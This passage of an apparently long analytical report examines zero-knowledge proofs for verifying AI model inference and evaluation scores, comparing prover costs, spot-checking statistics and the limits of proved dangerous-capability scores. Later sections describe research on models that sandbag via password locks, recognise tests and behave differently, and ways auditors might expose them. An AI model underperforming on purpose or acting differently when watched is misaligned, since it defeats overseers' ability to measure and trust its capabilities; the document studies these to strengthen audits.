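| zkGPT | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | one run of the model | CPU | 22 s | – | – | yes | no, one token |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 | – | 131 s, timed parts only | – | under 0.5 s | yes | no, proves the loss |
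| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s on one CPU core | no | yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | one H100 | 9.2 s on average | 18.8 MB | 17 s on 24 CPU threads | yes | one token by default |

The "no" entries for zkLLM and zkGPT are based on claims by DeepProve's developers, who compete with both. DeepProve covers every generated token, but on smaller models than those used with Sable or FlashProve.

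Sable's proof is almost 800 times the size of zkLLM's. zkLLM's proofs are short because it uses a commitment based on elliptic curves, while Sable and FlashProve use hashes and must include many Merkle tree paths in their proofs. A suite of 1,000 Sable proofs would fill about 141 gigabytes and take over five hours to verify on one CPU core. That is manageable for an auditor, but probably too much for a journalist who wants to check one headline score.

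Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by *recursion*, which means proving that the verifier accepted the long proof and publishing only this second, shorter proof. The second proof has to cover everything the verifier does, which for a 4,096-token text includes 4.2 million steps of the hash function. Only part of the second proof has been built so far. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds per step for that part, so the hashing would add about 12 seconds.

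### What 111 tokens per second means

FlashProve reports a speed of about 111 tokens per second for a model more than ten times the size of Sable's. It processes windows of 1,024 tokens in batches of 24, so a batch of 24,576 tokens takes about 221 seconds, or an average of 9.2 seconds per window. If all the proofs in a batch finish together, someone who needs only one may have to wait much longer than 9.2 seconds.

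Most of those 111 tokens are context. By default, a proof checks only the one token that follows the text in the window, so a 500-token answer would need 500 windows and take about 77 minutes. A set of 1,000 such answers would take about 1,280 GPU-hours.

Checking a whole answer in one window takes far less compute. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic also tried checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible, because a single run over the finished text already computes the scores at every position. The 1,000 answers would then take about 2.6 GPU-hours, if each question and its answer fit in the window together.

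However, Solberg notes that this second mode uses a looser rule than requiring each token to be the highest-scoring one. Anthropic used the looser rule because, according to Ticong, none of the 192 replies it took from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every token. A developer who generates the answers with the integer model can use the strict rule, which leaves no choice between tokens.

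According to Infobae, FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, too few for most reasoning models, and works only with *mixture-of-experts* models. These models divide many of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion weights but uses about 16 billion per token. The prover fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory because it loads the weights one layer at a time, but the machine also needs about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

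Anthropic compared FlashProve's proving time with the time vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, takes to read a prompt. FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time across runs, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Reading is much faster per token than writing, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, so the ratio would be lower if the baseline included generating the full answer. Sable's ratio, 41 to 50, uses a different baseline, Solberg's own program for running the integer model, so the two ratios don't show which prover is more efficient.

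Anthropic also reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, which would make FlashProve about 5,700 times faster. Anthropic published FlashProve's code, so anyone with an H100 can repeat the measurements, but Ticong notes that the company labels the repository an unmaintained research artifact.

### Attestable's claims

The company Attestable claims speeds close to Sable's. Infobae, relaying Anthropic's report, puts them at 53 to 77 tokens per second. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the lower figure is for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. The prover accepts texts of up to 16,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the model's limit.

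Attestable has not released its code. noze found that its announcement doesn't specify the proof system, the field size, or the number of positions the verifier checks in the encoded data, and includes no soundness analysis. The company claims resistance to quantum computers and 100 bits of security, meaning that a forger would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Outsiders can't check either claim without those details.

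Sable proves about 44 tokens per second for one text of 4,096 tokens and about 65 when it proves four together. These speeds are believable, but they don't show that the proofs are sound, because a program that skips a necessary check can be just as fast.

### Cost per weight and token

To compare systems tested on different models, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of weights P and the number of tokens n:

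c = t / (P · n).

Sable's 92.5-second proof works out to about 0.7 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long, or about 30 picoseconds. Liang and colleagues report 131 seconds for zkLLMPoT at 13 billion weights, or about 20 picoseconds per weight and token.

FlashProve's result depends on whether one counts all of the model's weights or only those in use. Dividing by the 16 billion weights in use gives 0.56 picoseconds, close to Sable's figure. Dividing by all 400 billion gives 0.02 picoseconds, which would make FlashProve look about 30 times as efficient as Sable.

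The prover may have to handle all of a model's weights, including those not used for a given token, so counting only the weights in use may understate its work. Solberg also tested Sable on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30 billion weights that uses a little over 3 billion per token. If proving time depended only on the weights in use, a proof for this model should take about a tenth as long as one for the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model, which uses all its weights. It took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8. Different tokens use different experts, so a text of 4,096 tokens probably involves nearly all of them. Sable's proving time for this model is therefore about 6 picoseconds per weight in use per token, roughly 11 times FlashProve's.

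In the formula, doubling the length of a text also doubles the work, although the computation for attention roughly quadruples. For the same total number of tokens, Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384.

Proofs for small models take more time per weight because some of the work doesn't shrink with the model. zkLLMPoT's times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights imply between 50 and 100 picoseconds per weight per token, several times its figure for a model with 13 billion weights. Hardware can matter even more. noze cites a paper by Xie, Lu and colleagues that reports 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights on a single processor core. That is about 19,000 picoseconds per weight, but the paper doesn't describe its experimental setup, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from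 the method.

Most importantly, the systems prove different things. zkLLMPoT's figure covers selected operations, FlashProve's covers one greedy token unless the user asks for more, and Sable's covers sampling and the stopping rule but hides nothing. FlashProve's figure per weight in use includes zero knowledge and is still slightly below Sable's for an ordinary model. This is the best sign so far that secrecy doesn't have to multiply the work of proving, though the two systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of secrecy.

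### A budget for 1,000 items

Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU rental prices. Each proof takes 92.5 seconds, which implies a rate of about $2.49 per GPU-hour. Proving results for a suite of 1,000 items, with one transcript of that length per item, would take about 26 GPU-hours and cost $64. The developer could finish within about an hour on 26 rented GPUs.

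Longer texts need a formula that separates the parts of the cost. Suppose the time for one text of n tokens has a fixed part, a part that grows with n, and a part for attention that grows with n². The four short texts and the one long text differ only in attention, so the extra 145 seconds give the last part. The single 4,096-token proof then gives the other two:

t(n) ≈ 39 + 0.0101n + 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ n² seconds.

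A formula with three unknowns can always fit three measurements, so the fit alone doesn't confirm the formula. But the formula implies that attention takes 193 of the 398 seconds at 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's statement that attention is about half the work at that length. The fixed 39 seconds also explain why proving four texts together saves money.

| 1,000 items with | GPU-hours | Cost | Basis |
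|---|---|---|---|
| one 4,096-token transcript each | 26 | $64 | measured time per proof |
| the same, four transcripts per proof | 18 | $44 | measured time per proof |
| ten samples per item | 257 | $640 | ten times the first row |
| one verdict per answer from a judge model | 51 | $128 | assumes a judge of the same size and 4,096 tokens |
| 20 separate verdicts per answer | 540 | $1,340 | the same assumption |
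| 16,384 tokens of reasoning each | 111 | $275 | measured time per proof |
| 65,536 tokens of reasoning each | 1,050 | $2,600 | formula, four times the longest test |
| one-million-token agent runs | 203,000 | $505,000 | formula, 61 times the longest test |

The first six rows are reasonable estimates for a model with about 32 billion weights. They assume that the developer accepts Sable's level of secrecy, which it wouldn't for a confidential model. The judge rows also assume that the answers are secret, whereas Sable publishes them.

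The 65,536-token row should be roughly right if the prover has enough memory. The last row shows only that the current method doesn't suit long agent runs, and I wouldn't defend it as an estimate.

Memory would be the first obstacle. Sable keeps the hidden states between layers while it works. With 64 layers, 5,120 numbers per hidden state and three bytes per number, storing these states for a million tokens would take about a terabyte, while Solberg's largest test used 188 gigabytes. Sable's field is also nearly too small. When attention covers about a million positions, the sum inside softmax can reach 2³⁰, about half of Sable's prime, so the sum for a text a few times longer could exceed the prime and wrap around.

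The harness affects the cost far more than the GPU price does. If an agent uses a million tokens but its harness clears the context after every 16,384, the developer can prove 62 separate texts in about 7 GPU-hours, for $17. One continuous text of a million tokens would take 203 GPU-hours and cost about $505. Real harnesses carry a summary or some recent turns from one context to the next, so the texts overlap and the true cost would be between these two figures. Both figures are also for a prover that handles all the turns in one context together, as zkAgent does and Sable doesn't.

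### Proving only a sample of the items

A developer can avoid most of this computation by *spot-checking*, which means committing to every transcript and grade, then proving only the items that the auditor picks at random. The commitments take little compute because they only require hashing the text. The developer also has to show that the committed grades add up to the announced score, which is a small calculation.

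Suppose a share f of the items is false, meaning that the committed model didn't produce the transcript or the grader didn't give the grade. One random check misses the false items with probability 1 − f, and n independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To find at least one false item with a probability of 95 per cent, the auditor needs

(1 − f)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f).

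For f = 0.05, this gives 58.4, so 59 checks are enough. In a suite of 1,000 items, 57 are enough, because the auditor never picks the same item twice. With Sable, 59 proofs take an hour and a half and cost less than $4. Spot-checks also expose less of the model than full proofs do. If 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, as Solberg calculates for Sable, the developer could run about 320 suites with spot-checks before reaching that number, instead of 19 with full proofs.

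The guarantee is weaker in return. A developer who falsifies 4 per cent of the items has about a 9 per cent chance of passing all 59 checks, and could add up to 4 points to the score. An error of that size hardly matters if the developer claims 84 per cent and the customer needs at least 60, but it matters a great deal if a rule sets the pass mark at 80.

On a suite of 1,000 items with a pass mark of 800, a developer who reports 850 correct answers is hiding a failure only if at least 51 of those answers are wrong. If the reported score is 800, one wrong answer counted as correct is enough.

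| Reported score | Fewest false items that could hide a failure | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 51 | 56 |
| 810 | 11 | 238 |
| 800 | 1 | 950 |

Spot-checking saves almost nothing when the announced score is at the pass mark, so the developer might as well prove everything. The rules can therefore base the number of checks on the announced score. On a test of dangerous abilities, the same calculation applies to scores just below the danger threshold.

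An auditor who can see the grades needs fewer checks, because a developer who wants a high score has no reason to falsify answers that are marked wrong. Suppose the developer reports 200 correct answers out of 1,000 on a hard test with a pass mark of 150. To hide a failure, at least 51 of those 200 must be false, and ten random checks among the 200 have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If the developer wants a low score, the auditor should instead sample the answers marked wrong.

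One failed check must invalidate the whole evaluation. If the developer lost only the points for that item, it could falsify 50 items, expect the auditor to catch about three, and keep the points for the other 47. A missing proof counts as a failure here too.

The draw needs the same protection as a sampling seed. If each draw gives a 5 per cent chance of escape, a developer who can redraw the sample privately will need only about 20 attempts to escape. To keep the overall chance at 5 per cent against a developer who makes a billion attempts, the auditor would have to check about 370 of the 1,000 items. If the auditor sends a nonce after the commitments are made, checking 57 items is still enough.

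### Sampling inside each transcript

The auditor can also choose parts of the computation within every item, instead of choosing whole items. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) samples layers, using a modified version of DeepProve, and reports tests on models from GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. Song, whose FlashProve-Next samples smaller blocks of computation, says the prototype of such a layer-sampling system is not zero-knowledge.

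Checking only some of a model's layers is a poor guarantee for a single important answer, because one falsified layer can change the answer completely. If a model has 80 layers and the auditor checks 8, a developer who falsifies one layer escapes detection nine times out of ten.

Across a suite, layer sampling works as well as checking whole items. Suppose the developer falsifies one layer in each of 50 items. If the auditor checks a tenth of the layers in every item, the probability that all 50 go undetected is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. Proving a tenth of the items in full gives nearly the same figure. Layer sampling does better against a developer who substitutes a different model, because then most layers are false and almost any check finds one. But it requires the developer to commit to the values between layers for every item, which takes far more storage than committing to the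 text.

The published timings for the layer-sampling system are preliminary. Most are single observations, and the 70-billion-weight test ran once. The proofs also used locally generated test parameters instead of a trusted setup, and did not use an outside randomness beacon.

### Lighter protocols

Anchuri and colleagues go further and do without a full proof. The server computes the answer as usual and commits to all the intermediate values in a Merkle tree. It then reveals only the values along a path through the network, and the client checks that each one follows from the values that feed into it.

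For Llama-2-7B, committing to all the values takes 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one position takes 0.007 milliseconds once the data is in the GPU's memory. zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds for the same model, tens of thousands of times as long. The faster method produces a larger proof, about 1.7 megabytes after compression, compared with 0.18 megabytes for zkLLM.

The speed comes from replacing a cryptographic assumption with a statistical one. Anchuri and colleagues assume that models which behave differently also have clearly different intermediate values, so checking a few values will expose a substitute. Their experiments support this for the models they tested. An evaluation must also guard against a developer who runs the right model but changes a few values to turn a wrong answer into a right one, which leaves far fewer errors for the check to find.

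This is acceptable when the client checks many answers and the provider would lose a lot from being caught once. A company that secretly served a cheaper model to millions of customers, for example, would soon fail a check. This is harder to accept for an evaluation, because it happens only once and the developer may need to alter only a few answers.

Secrecy is the larger problem for a confidential model. The client holds only a commitment to the weights, so the server sends roughly twice as much data, presumably because it also has to reveal the weights along the path. That would be about 3 megabytes of weights per check before compression. Llama-2-7B takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so about 4,500 checks on non-overlapping paths would reveal all of it. Random paths overlap, so the real number would be higher, but a developer still couldn't safely offer such checks to the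 public.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) starts from methods that let a server run a model on a prompt it can't read. It turns them into a check on the server by adding a few extra tokens to the computation, and says that this is typically faster than a zero-knowledge proof. In an evaluation, such methods could let the auditor reuse a private test without showing the questions to the developer. But the result would convince only that auditor, unless the auditor could also prove to others what it had sent and received.

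## Why a proved dangerous-capability score is only a lower bound

With full proofs or enough spot-checks, a developer can show how the committed weights scored under one set of rules. But a regulator worried about a dangerous skill needs to know how well those weights could do for someone who keeps trying better prompts, tools and settings. Evaluators call trying to bring out a model's full ability *elicitation*.

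### One score and the maximum

Let e stand for one complete way of using the model: the prompts, the harness, the tools, the number of tokens and attempts, and any further training. Let S(e) be the model's average score on the suite when someone uses it in that way, and let E be the set of all the ways a capable user could try. The model's capability for that user is

c = max S(e), over all e in E.

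A committed evaluation fixes one member of E, say e₀. A maximum is at least as large as each of the values it covers, so

c ≥ S(e₀).

Suppose a regulator calls a model dangerous when c reaches a threshold τ. If S(e₀) is at least τ, then so is c, and a proof of the score shows that the model is dangerous by this definition. If S(e₀) is below τ, c could still reach τ, so a proof of the score doesn't show that the model is safe.

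*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The model at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. Another team then built a harness called Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and 100 per cent with several. A valid proof of the first score would remain valid after the second result.

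The set E depends on the user. A customer of an online service can change the prompts and tools, while someone who has stolen the weights can also retrain the model, so c is at least as high for the thief. Barnett and Thiergart add that an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator has brought out.

### When even the lower bound fails

The inequality concerns the average score S(e₀), but a proof covers particular runs with particular seeds. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is about 5 points, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the average is at least about 42 per cent. A proved score of 50 therefore wouldn't show with that confidence that the average is above a threshold of 45.

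A proved score can also exceed the model's real ability if the model memorised the answers or the grader marked wrong answers as correct. The test also may not measure the danger well. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that scores 60 per cent on a set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks aren't drawn from it. A regulator who acts on a high score needs a separate argument that the tested skill leads to harm.

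### How much elicitation changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026, the organisation behind it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

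| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

One model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. An evaluator couldn't have found the best setting just by spending more, because the 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7 per cent run about $26,000. Raising the reasoning effort doesn't always raise the score either, since "low" did worse than "none" with the Standard harness.

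OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while using about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

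A larger token budget can also raise scores, though only on some benchmarks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Both averages have a spread of more than 10 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Larger budgets added only 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose usual budget is already as high as 16 million tokens.

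Feedback can matter more than length. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model submit repeated answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the harness marked each answer right or wrong. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether an attack worked.

For hacking, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect as a time horizon, given in human working time like METR's but at an 80 per cent success rate. The best models' time horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI cautions that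 its samples are too small for precise success rates, and that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software tasks.

Further training can raise a score from zero to expert level. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 0 on one set of long-form biology questions because it refused to answer them. After the team trained it to comply, use a web browser and solve biology problems, it scored above the human experts on those questions. A proof of the original score would have been correct, but it would not have shown how high the model could score after further training.

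The same training didn't raise the model to expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and having several copies vote on each answer didn't help. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" danger level in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testing a retrained model goes further than testing the released model alone, but it still assumes a particular attacker. Wallace and colleagues imagined one who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

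### Models that underperform on purpose

In the examples so far, scores were low because evaluators hadn't yet found a better method. A model can also *sandbag*, or hide what it can do. Researchers study this with *password-locked* models, which they train to perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer 20 per cent of dangerous questions correctly, or 80 per cent if the prompt includes "heron-4471". The developer commits to the weights, the auditor runs the tests without the phrase, and the proved score is 20 per cent. The proof is correct, but the relation covers only whether weights W gave answers y to tests d, not whether those answers reflect the model's full ability. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the developer never swaps the weights, and a customer who knows the phrase gets the 80 per cent performance from the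 same W.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts could catch sandbagging models. One team trained five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits as a distraction. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal values. It classified one of the five models correctly, flagging all three harmless models and missing one sandbagger. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

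The hardest sandbaggers to detect were those trained to imitate the outputs of a real, weaker model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, gives a theoretical reason. If a strong model answers every question exactly as a weaker one would, no rule for grading the answers can tell the two apart, however many questions are asked. Pretending to be stronger is harder, because a model that can't distinguish two inputs has to treat them alike, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability must assume that the model is cooperating. Real imitations may be imperfect and leave traces, but a zero-knowledge proof that releases only the score hides those traces.

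Methods that use the weights have done better. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a question from the hidden subject restored its full performance every time. The same training also improved some harmless models, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding random noise to the weights can raise the scores of sandbagging models, presumably because noise disrupts the underperformance more easily than the underlying skill.

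In a confidential evaluation, the auditor doesn't have the weights, so the developer would have to apply these methods and prove the results. For noise injection, the auditor's nonce could determine the noise, and the developer would prove the result of a second evaluation with the altered weights.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can selectively fail a test only if something in the prompt distinguishes the test from ordinary use. A password is an artificial signal of this kind, but models also detect natural ones. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which frontier models distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones well above chance. In other work it cites, manipulating models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models.

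Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but counting these remarks gives only a minimum for how often they suspect one, since a model can notice a test without saying so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed the model's tendency to mention being tested, it became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. These results are about behaviour more than skill, but a model that recognises a test of dangerous skills could fail it deliberately.

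The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. An auditor could require the same check on committed transcripts, with a proof of the grading. But thezvi doubts that the visible reasoning of more capable models will keep revealing plans to sandbag.

A committed evaluation should at least avoid adding clues that the model is being tested. The nonce affects only the seed, so it doesn't have to appear in the prompt. Signed tool receipts and task numbers are riskier, and the harness should remove them before passing a tool's reply to the model.

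### Letting the auditor choose the prompts

A developer who wants a low score has no reason to look for a good prompt, so the auditor can choose the prompts and the harness instead. The auditor should reveal them only after the developer has committed to the weights, as Liang and colleagues require for test texts. The developer then can't train the model to fail under those particular prompts.

This doesn't help against a password. There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ten-character strings of lower-case letters and digits, so an auditor who tries a million of them has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the right one. Even when the developer is honest, building a good harness usually takes several rounds of reading failed attempts and fixing what went wrong. An auditor who sees only the score can't do that and would need confidential access to the transcripts.

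### Proving a search over many methods

The rules can also list K ways of using the model, e₁ to e_K, and require the developer to report the best result. This gives a higher lower bound, c ≥ max S(eₖ).

A developer can show that the model has an ability by proving only the best result. But to show that none of 50 methods exceeded some score, it has to account for all 50, because a developer who wants the model to look harmless would leave out the most successful one. At the earlier estimate of $64 per 1,000-item suite, full proofs for 50 methods would cost $3,200. Checking 59 random items for each method would cost about $190, but a 1-point error in any one score would then go undetected more than half the time.

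The best of many results is partly luck, as with seed grinding. If all 50 methods have a true score of 50 per cent and each gets 100 fresh questions, the best will typically score about 61 per cent. The auditor should therefore run the winning method again on new questions before treating its score as a lower bound.

Searching over token budgets requires fewer runs, because one long run contains all the shorter ones. The developer can prove a single set of long runs and publish the score that the model had reached at each budget, as long as the harness doesn't tell the model its limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure whether such a curve is still rising by comparing the score y at the largest budget B with the score at half that budget:

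g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

If a score rises from 20 per cent at 5 million tokens to 23 per cent at 10 million, g, the gain for every tenfold increase in tokens, is about 10 percentage points. They treat a g below 1 point as weak remaining growth, but warn that a flat curve describes only their test procedure and that other tools or ways of spending the tokens might still raise the score.

Long runs are also the most expensive to prove. At the earlier estimate of $17 per million tokens for a harness that often clears its context, proving 50 million tokens would cost about $850, even for a model with 32 billion weights. AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive run with that limit. The prover might have fewer tokens to cover, because AISI's count includes text that the model rereads on every turn. But a developer paying for proofs still has a reason to prefer small token budgets.

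### Proving that fine-tuning took place

A little training can undo sandbagging and refusals, so the auditor could require it before the test. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can prove such training was done while hiding the weights and the training data. It uses LoRA, which leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B might be 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096, so the developer trains about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

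In each training step, the model first computes its loss on an example. A *backward pass* then computes how each number in B and A affects that loss, and an update changes those numbers slightly to reduce it. zkLoRA proves all three parts with sumcheck and lookup arguments, and reports tests on models with up to 13 billion weights.

In a committed evaluation, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The developer commits to W.
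2. The auditor chooses the training examples, the number of steps and the size of each update.
3. The developer trains the model, commits to the new weights W′, and proves that they follow from W by the stated procedure.
4. The auditor reveals the tests, and the developer proves the score of W′.

The number of training steps largely determines how much computation the proof takes. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. Taylor and colleagues' success with a single example suggests that a short run might undo some sandbagging. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Proving that training would mean proving the attempts as well as the updates.

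Training does not always reveal a model's hidden abilities. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on subjects where it wasn't sandbagging did not restore its performance on the subjects where it was, so the auditor has to know what the model is concealing. They also note that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply correct examples of attacks that no human has thought of.

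*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* offers some help to auditors who know less than the model. In its tests on mathematics, science and programming, combining supervised training with reinforcement learning reliably restored performance, even though the supervisors couldn't fully check the answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* notes that the tasks were short, the sandbagging may have been superficial, and the method works only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment.

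Training may also teach the model a new skill. The score of W′ is still a lower bound on c for anyone who can retrain the model, such as a thief, but it may overstate what an ordinary customer could do. The developer also now has a more dangerous model to keep secure.

### Safety margins and untried methods

A regulator can allow for better methods by requiring the proved score to be well below the danger threshold τ. If no untried method can add more than Δ points to the proved average score s, then c ≤ s + Δ, so the model is below the threshold whenever s + Δ < τ. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who claim a model is incapable of causing harm must show a large margin, because later advances in harnesses could make the model dangerous.

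The margin Δ is hard to choose. In AISI's illustration, a model scores 5 per cent with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, which would require a margin of 25 points. Astra's best scores with the two harnesses differed by 37 points, and GPT-4 Turbo gained 95 points on its hacking test. With a margin of 95 points, a model would have to score below 5 per cent to pass, even if the threshold were 100 per cent.

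A margin in human working time might work better. AISI's larger budget multiplied the time horizon by about seven. If a regulator sets the danger threshold at 40-hour tasks and assumes that no better method multiplies the horizon by more than seven, a model with a proved horizon of 2 hours passes and one with 8 hours fails. But the factor of seven comes from past models and one kind of change, and AISI finds that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

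Each remedy tests more members of E but leaves others untested. Suppose a developer proves the scores of a thousand methods, and the highest is 20 per cent. Those proofs are consistent both with a model that can never do better and with a password-locked model that scores 100 per cent when given the right phrase. To rule out the second model, someone has to assume something about the untried methods, for example that training would have revealed any concealed skill, or that attackers won't find a method much better than those the auditor found.

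The exception is a product so restricted that the auditor can test every possible use. If a public kiosk lets visitors choose one of ten fixed questions and always answers with greedy decoding, ten proofs cover everything a visitor could do. This holds only while the model stays inside the kiosk, because anyone who copied the weights could use them in other ways.

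## What regulators and outside researchers could rely on

Most products are less restricted than that kiosk, so a regulator who receives a proved score still has to decide how much to conclude from it. Suppose a developer writes in a safety report that "the model scored 12% on suite X, below our threshold". The suite has 1,000 questions, the threshold is 20%, and the developer attaches a valid proof.

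### One sentence from a safety report

| Part of the claim | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The committed weights gave these answers | Proved | Proof of the model's computation |
| The developer didn't pick a lucky or unlucky seed | Proved, given a fresh nonce | The proof and the auditor's nonce |
| The committed grader and formula give 12% | Proved | Proof of the grading |
| A secret judge model gave these grades | Provable at higher cost | A second model proof for every verdict |
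| An agent's tool replies were genuine | Provable at higher cost | zkTLS, zkVMs or signed replies |
| Other harnesses, or a retrained copy, also score below 20% | Provable at higher cost, one method at a time | A new evaluation for each |
| Customers get the tested model | Outside the score's proof | Separate proofs of live answers |
| The developer fixed the weights before seeing the tests | Outside any proof | Dated public records and the auditor's word |
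| The grades are right | Outside any proof | Human graders |
| No method would reach 20% | Outside any proof | An assumption about untried methods |
| Suite X measures the danger | Outside any proof | Expert judgement |
| 20% is the right threshold | Outside any proof | Expert and political judgement |

The proof covers an integer model, but most readers will assume it covers the one customers use, which is normally a floating-point model. Solberg compared integer and floating-point versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the integer version scored 80.4 per cent and the floating-point version 81.8. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 92.2 and 93.9. Differences of this size matter only near a threshold, but the answers also differed in style. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a long step-by-step style, compared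 with 92 for the floating-point version.

A developer could close this gap by serving the integer model to everyone. In Solberg's tests of Qwen2.5-32B with 32 requests at a time, the integer version generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a common 8-bit version and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

The developer would then have to prove that its live answers come from the committed weights. For a model with 0.6 billion weights, Song found that proving an answer took about 103 times as long as generating it. Proving a random 1 per cent of answers would therefore roughly double the computation required. If a provider secretly used another model for one answer in 100, this audit would have a 95 per cent chance of catching it within about 30,000 answers, which a popular service would produce quickly. The audit would be far less likely to catch a provider that switched models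 for only one customer, and it wouldn't cover copies that the developer runs only for its own staff.

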